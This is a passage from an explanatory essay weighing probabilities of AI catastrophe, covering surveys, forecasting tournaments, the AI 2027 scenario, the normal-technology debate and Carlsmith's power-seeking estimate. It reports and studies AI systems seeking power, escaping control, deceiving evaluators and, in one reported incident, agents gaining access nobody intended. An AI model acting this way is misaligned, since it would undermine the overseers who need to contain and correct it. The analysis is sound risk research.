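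Some people who warn about AI have worked out this objection themselves. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called it "good-story bias". If films, television and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make good stories and underestimate that of dull ones. Bostrom asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Such an ending might be much more likely than one in which heroes repel an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

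Bostrom's correction moves probability from dramatic scenarios to boring ones, and he thought this might raise the total for existential risks as a group. For AI, it would count against a long war between people and marching robots, but not against a quiet failure in which people depend on systems they no longer understand and then find they can't switch them off. Other biases can lead people to underestimate the risk. Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that nobody has lived through an extinction, and that people tend to treat the disasters they have lived through as an upper limit on what can happen.

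Yudkowsky had made a broader case against science fiction a year earlier in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay now on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought this was harmful even when nobody treated the stories as predictions. A forecaster can assign probabilities to many possible futures, but a novelist has to choose one and fill it with detail, even without knowing what would happen.

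He described the problem in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so a claim that takes 100 bits to identify is one among roughly a million trillion trillion. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out such a claim without the 98 bits of evidence needed to narrow the possibilities to four. That narrowing is nearly all the work of forecasting, and starting from a film lets people skip it. The argument applies equally to people who dismiss AI risk because *The Terminator* is silly, since they also let a screenwriter choose which possibility gets discussed.

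Yudkowsky noted that people who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. He thought viewers treated the events as a precedent to learn from, as if they had happened on another planet. This was his own observation of how people argue, which he did not test.

The experimental evidence is better for a related error, the conjunction fallacy. Two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone, but a story that links them often seems more probable. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet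 invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the suspension and the invasion together.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none knowingly contradicted themselves. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, and people find an event easier to believe when they have a reason for it. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argued that each detail futurists add to a prediction makes it more persuasive but less probable.

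Huang could fairly apply his objection to any detailed story of AI catastrophe. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 33% chance. A reader who finds every step believable may think the whole story is about 80% likely. But a general warning that people may somehow lose control of AI doesn't depend on one story. If there were ten independent ways for that to happen, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 26%. People tend to underestimate that kind of total because no single route seems likely and the routes together don't make a story.

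The evidence about films is less direct. In a survey experiment on American attitudes to "killer robots", published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had watched more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or people uneasy about such weapons may be drawn to such films. Opposing a weapon is also different from thinking that AI will probably end humanity, so the finding gives Huang's psychological point only modest support.

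In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published within weeks of Huang's No Priors interview, Dario Amodei also objected to people who discuss AI risk in terms that recall religion or science fiction. The essay still warns of serious danger, and its title comes from a line in the science-fiction film *Contact*.

### What a detailed scenario can establish

*AI 2027* is the best-known recent attempt to tell the story of an AI catastrophe in detail. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The scenario follows an invented company whose AI systems take over more and more of the company's research, until they improve faster than anyone can supervise them. In one ending the company races ahead and its AI kills humanity, and in the other it slows down and people keep control.

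The scenario is written as fiction to make its forecast specific enough to criticise. A general prediction that AI will soon be powerful is hard to prove wrong, but a scenario has to specify who does what and when, which readers can check. This one had the US Defense Department sign large contracts with leading AI companies in late 2026, but the department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, as the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* pointed out soon afterwards.

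A scenario can also show which assumption its conclusion depends on most. In *AI 2027*, that assumption is that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Other assumptions matter too. dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that in the scenario both the United States and China set up special economic zones, which remove some of the obstacles that would otherwise slow the spread of AI. A critic who thinks governments would be slower can identify the exact step they think is wrong.

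A scenario cannot show how likely it is to happen. A story with twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 12% chance of coming true as written. The authors did not present theirs as a certainty, and an appendix explains why their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Whether a predicted date proves right or a year off matters little to their wider claim. The Defense Department contracts show that the military wanted AI sooner than the authors expected, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system would turn on people.

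### The case against that needs no fiction

The fullest reply to this way of thinking is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity and the internet, not trivial. They expected AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely and worried about its effects on jobs, inequality and democracy. They disagreed with people who hold the opposing view about how greater capability would lead to catastrophe.

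Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Greater capability can bring greater power, which can lead to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nothing can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on making sure it has the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to prevent such a system from gaining power.

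In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, although their brains are much the same. AI is another such tool, they argued, so an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI. They expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

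If they are right about this, ordinary engineering offers many means of control. Organisations can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and give it only the access its task requires. They can also install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor thought companies would mostly want to take these precautions, since an unreliable system is bad for business. They cited self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has done well while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks, fell behind or left the business. They still wanted regulation, because firms in many industries had neglected safety when other people suffered the consequences.

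Narayanan and Kapoor tested the premises directly when they discussed misalignment. In one famous thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as it can. They replied that nobody would trust such a system with important decisions until it had handled smaller ones well. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would soon be sent for repair. This is a good answer to fables about machines that take instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the possibility that a system behaves well in tests and badly later. They recognised that possibility, but regarded deception as an engineering problem and thought better AI would also help people detect it.

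Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it was. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. This view gives Huang's position some respectable support, but it stops well short of calling the danger "complete nonsense", since astronomers had good reason to keep watching the asteroid until they had those measurements.

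The AI Futures Project replied in the summer of 2025, disagreeing mainly about how capable AI would become. It expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and saw no reason for progress to stop near the human level. It argued that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found amateurs who did better, and then ways of combining their forecasts that did better still. It compared treating today's best performance as the limit to timing the fastest human runner and taking the result for the speed of light.

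The group also doubted that organisations would be as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but one survey had found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, largely without going through their institutions. The group thought the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It accepted that monitoring and restricted access would help control AI near the human level, but thought they would fail against much more capable AI, just as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence service. Even spy agencies, which have excellent computer security, still have to worry about their employees' loyalty.

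The AI Futures Project was most critical of the idea of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had given nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk, yet on the forecasting site Metaculus the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group saw AI catastrophe as harder to estimate than nuclear war, but not different in kind. It also recalled that in early 2020 some people called a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to prepare for because it depended on unproven assumptions. The group admitted that this example was favourable, since many other scares came to nothing, but it does show that waiting for proof can be dangerous when a threat grows quickly.

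Another critique, the LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is normal. The essay still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies might be correct.

The two sides' policies can work against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted many people to have powerful AI, so that no single company or government dominated and defenders had good tools. If a superintelligence could escape control, spreading the technology would give it more chances to escape. Restricting AI to a few closely watched developers would reduce that danger but concentrate power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor feared.

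The Hugging Face hack is more relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than to the paperclip story. Their safeguards work only if an AI system has no more access than people give it, and OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that an agent might escape and copy itself, and they relied on defences elsewhere, such as stronger computer security, to limit the harm. The breach shows that keeping power away from a capable system is a hard engineering problem, though one breach doesn't show that such defences will fail against more capable systems. Huang drew much the same lesson when he told Ezra Klein that the incident was partly a failure of containment.

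## Asking experts and forecasters for a probability

One way to get a probability is to ask people who may have some idea, since arguments about goals, resources and containment do not give one by themselves. Huang has dismissed the published odds of extinction as made up. Some are one person's guess, but others come from surveys and tournaments in which hundreds or thousands of people answered the same questions.

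### How a number is elicited

Elicitation means getting probability estimates from people by a set procedure. The organisers decide whom to ask, how to word the question, whether to give a deadline, and how to combine the answers. Any of these decisions can greatly change the result.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, while the audience's median before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The wording differed slightly, the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. People who go to an event about existential risk are also more likely to be worried about it already.

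The probability of a danger depends on the deadline, because it has more time to happen by 2100 than by 2035. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is much more alarming than the same figure for the rest of the century. If a question has no deadline, some people will think of their own lifetimes and others of the next thousand years.

A group's combined estimate can depend heavily on whether it is a median or a mean. Suppose seven people answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 70%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by seven, is about 16%. If the most worried person had said 99% instead of 70%, the mean would have risen to about 20% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

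The median is the middle answer in the group. The mean is a better guide for someone who trusts all seven respondents equally and can't tell which is right, but a single careless answer of 70% can outweigh several careful low ones. From the same seven answers, one journalist could accurately report that the typical respondent sees a 5% chance of disaster, and another that the average estimate is 16%.

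### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The best-known survey had almost exactly this gap between its median and its mean. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 (about 15%) took part.

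Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. In a separate question, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five possible long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
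| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of such machines is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

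The first three questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 5% that people often quote as the chance of extinction is closer to a measure of existential risk. Katja Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents' written comments suggest that it may be a small part.

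The second row of the table suggests that the wording of a question affects the estimates. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity's future; deliberate misuse is another. The figure for loss of control should therefore be no higher than the figure for all AI advances, yet its median was twice as high. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. No researcher saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves, but the pattern resembles what Tversky and Kahneman found in Istanbul, where forecasters thought an event more likely when the question supplied a cause.

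The researchers' answers about timing were even less consistent. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a difference of nearly 70 years is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that if small changes in a question produce large changes in the answers, even the combined answer is not an accurate guide.

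Another common criticism is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence against the criticism is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%. Committed worriers therefore did not produce the result, but many of the respondents had hardly considered the matter.

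Other surveys of researchers have given different results. In the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who study language and computing, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

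### The tournament of 2022

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, brought such specialists together with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and, according to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Institute, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

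The Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would say, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It could not simply pay the people whose forecasts about 2100 turned out to be right, because nobody can check those forecasts for decades.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. These figures are for extinction alone, so they do not contradict the higher medians in the AI Impacts survey. The experts were clearly more worried, but there were few of them, so the ratio of eight is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for their median ran from 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters.

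The two groups disagreed most about AI, but they also disagreed about other risks. The experts as a whole gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 1%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Knowledge of AI can't explain that pattern, so some of the difference between the groups probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

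Recruitment probably contributed as well. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many of the movement's members consider extinction risks a priority. A commenter on the Institute's announcement also noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who took the subject most seriously.

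The superforecasters' near-term forecasts give Huang some support. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, close to Huang's "0%" for the same year. But when asked to assume that AI as capable as people, or able to transform the economy, would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk by 2100, to above 1.5%. Much of the reassurance in their forecasts therefore depended on powerful AI being slow to arrive.

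The Institute also surveyed college graduates and found that the way it asked the question greatly affected their estimates. Those who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5%, or 1 in 20, for human extinction by 2100. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and their median was about 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw* (2025), a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the two results differ by a factor of 750,000.

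Percentages may make people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of freak accidents may make them think of tiny ones. Either way, many of the graduates can't have had a definite probability in mind before they read the question. AI Impacts replied that its own respondents were unlikely to have made this mistake, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. The reply is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it directly by repeating the experiment with AI researchers.

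### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The most regular source since then is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025. The institute is questioning AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month for three years, so the panel can show how the same people change their minds.

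Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. That supports Huang's advice to consult more than one or two chief executives. Disagreement between the panel's experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a single number doesn't show.

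The panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow and AI in 2030 was only a capable assistant. The figure rose to 10% if AI in 2030 could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates were 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the faster one.

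These are not estimates of extinction, or even quite of existential risk. The question covers a disaster that kills a billion people, even though humanity might recover, but excludes a permanent machine takeover that kills less than a tenth of the population. The figures do show that experts' expectations depend heavily on the pace of AI progress.

An overall estimate would also need a probability for each pace of progress, and an earlier attempt to get these probabilities went wrong. The Institute had reported that experts gave a 28% chance to slow progress by 2030. But the question had asked forecasters to predict how the panel itself would judge progress in 2030. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it slow, and would answer 25% despite seeing no chance of slow progress. The Institute revised its report after critics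 pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The same panel thought a smaller AI disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters do not play down every danger from AI. The public's median was 35%.

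Superforecasters have also raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The superforecasters' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise. They also gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and expected this around 2047 if it happened. The 2022 tournament used different definitions and may have involved different superforecasters. But those superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction when they assumed such AI would arrive by 2070, so their 0.38% is probably out of date.

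Another large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think. It involved three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 risks, which ranged from familiar present-day harms to unprecedented ones. Catastrophic harm need not be existential, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 3% or 5% of the earlier studies. But they are strong evidence that concern about severe harm isn't confined to a few people at Anthropic.

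### Why discussion barely narrowed the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not materially move either side, although participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Discussion should bring people closer together if they disagree because they have different information.

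Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this account. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. But people who sincerely believed that powerful AI was some decades away would also give low estimates for the near future and high ones for later. The format may also have been partly responsible. Former participants recalled large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of a week or more for a reply.

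In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a smaller and more intensive version, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

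The gap was also large without the unusual definition. When the Institute asked instead for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

Participants also searched for events that could settle the argument by 2030. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. A sceptic could accept such a finding and still expect people to contain the systems, while a worried expert who saw no such finding by 2030 could still expect one in 2035. An incident like the Hugging Face hack may therefore change fewer minds than either side expects. In *Conditional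 Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions of this kind, and came up with 75.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The median concerned participant gave 40%. The Institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought people who predicted otherwise should have to prove it.

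Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, proposed a simpler explanation, that many experts do not know the arguments. He surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people control, and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control and would develop a drive to preserve itself.

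People in the first group were less familiar with the ideas used in safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or heard only the name. The term means that resources and continued operation are useful for most goals. Those respondents can hardly have rejected the idea after careful thought.

Field's results don't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. Only about 9% of his respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than other respondents about some standard machine-learning methods. The sceptics in the Institute's study spent weeks hearing the case for concern without becoming more concerned,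 so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

About 77% of Field's respondents, including many who thought people overstate catastrophic risks, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about those risks. This position is more moderate than Huang's, and people can hold it without settling on a probability.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

Huang complained that such figures are "not grounded in science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", made a more careful academic version of this argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a forecast should influence policy only if there is good reason to trust it, and they considered three possible sources of such a reason.

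One basis for a probability is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of thousands of comparable drivers, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Another basis is a tested theory, such as the physics astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. There is no comparable theory of how AI will affect society. That leaves personal judgment, which might still be worth trusting if the person had a good record with similar questions.

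Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone had such a record for rare events, and a simple calculation shows the difficulty. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each is only 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will happen and the forecaster will look sensible. Even if 1% were correct, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no disasters. A forecaster can therefore overestimate rare dangers by a factor of ten for years without anyone being able to tell, and underestimates are just as hard to detect.

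Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who design forecasting tournaments, wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such tournaments are "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and nobody knows which short-term events are good signs of long-term outcomes.

Results from the 2022 tournament support them. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute's fuller account, reports no correlation between people's accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Those results give no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3% over the other.

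Both groups had underestimated AI progress, which gives some reason to think their forecasts tended to assume slower progress than actually occurred. Forecasters underestimated progress again in 2026. In April and May, the Institute's experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

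Not all forecasters have been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. Their long-term worries had not spoiled their judgment about the next year, but predicting test scores is very different from predicting the fate of humanity.

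### Replies to the argument

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered the essay within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argued that probabilities are useful even for unique events and can help with policy. Giving numbers makes disagreements visible, whereas two officials who both call a catastrophe "unlikely" may not realise that one means 10% and the other means one in a million.

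AI Impacts defended surveys more modestly, arguing that even if their numbers are poor forecasts, they can disprove the once common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. Grace recommended treating the figures as rough estimates that justify more serious investigation, not as exact numbers to act on.

Estimates can also be useful for comparing policies, even if their absolute level is wrong. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters considered whether AI might help someone start an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The median expert put the existing risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies used safeguards and the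 law required firms to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Even if every one of those estimates is three times too high, the experts still expect the two measures to remove most of the added risk. The researchers could also check one of the study's forecasts straight away. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, AI already matched them. However, epidemics have a long history, so estimates of them have a firmer basis than estimates of extinction from AI.

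The most general reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to state a probability. Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would, for simplicity, cost $100 trillion. The law is worth passing if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures and still rejects the law is acting as though the chance is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about unreliable estimates applies to that unstated estimate too.

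They proposed that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also thought that a democratic state needs better grounds than a disputed guess before it restricts people's freedom. With the invented figures above, the $10 billion law would be worth passing at either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%, so nobody would need to decide between them. A law costing $1 trillion would need a chance above 10%, so it would not be worth passing at either estimate. The disagreement would matter for a law costing $100 billion, which would be worth passing at 3% but not at 0.38%.

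## Calculating a probability from its parts, and what zero means

An analyst can work out the chance of an AI catastrophe by listing the steps that would lead to it, estimating the chance of each one and multiplying those estimates, rather than weighing everything at once. The estimates are still guesses, but other people can see which ones matter most and put in their own.

### Carlsmith's six premises

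The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from humanity without anyone intending it. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

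He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
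| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%, but he gave no new values for the individual premises. Both figures are for existential catastrophe, not extinction, and leave out other dangers, such as people deliberately misusing AI.

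He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. He also saw a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control. He therefore gave each of these two premises a probability of only 40%.

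Doubling both of those values to 80% raises the total to 21%, while cutting both to 10% lowers it to 0.3%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Carlsmith's 65% probability that such systems would be possible and affordable is the most obviously outdated value, since he chose it before ChatGPT existed. Raising only that value to 95% increases the total from 5.1% to 7.5%. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't produce a very high estimate in this calculation. The result depends more on whether people can build systems that don't seek power, and whether they can recover if they fail.

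### Whether a long chain misleads

A long chain of premises can push an estimate too low. Few people like to call anything about the future 99% certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than 26% from six premises, or 11% from ten, even if the ten are the same argument split into smaller steps. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage, that would suggest that people were bad at controlling them, so the chance of worse damage should rise.

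A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith treated his total as a lower bound for this reason, and thought he would probably add a percentage point or two.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster by then. He called this "an awful lot of confidence" in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum post about the work.

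*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith asked what a catastrophe would require, when he could have asked what safety would require. If safety requires four things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is only 41%. The same reluctance to give probabilities above 80% now makes the future look alarming, although failing to become safe need not mean a catastrophe.

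Carlsmith replied to this kind of criticism that some events do require many things to go wrong, and that an estimate made in one step can hide this. He also redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking with the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

A list of premises can also push an estimate too high if its author chose premises that lead towards the conclusion. Carlsmith's six premises all describe one route to disaster. A reader who doubts the whole picture still has to imagine AI systems doing $1 trillion of damage before estimating whether worse would follow, and may settle on a middling number for lack of a better one. Someone with no opinion who answers 50% to every premise gets a total of 1.6%, which most people would consider a serious risk of existential catastrophe.

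Carlsmith had some of these doubts himself. His argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He added that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it. Other philosophers have attacked particular premises. For example, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* disputes how much mathematical results about power-seeking can establish about real AI systems.

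Both objections depend on people's tendency to avoid extreme probabilities. That tendency makes the estimate from a long chain of premises far too low if catastrophe is nearly certain, and too high if one of the premises is nearly impossible. Better evidence about each step would help in either case.

### How engineers model risk

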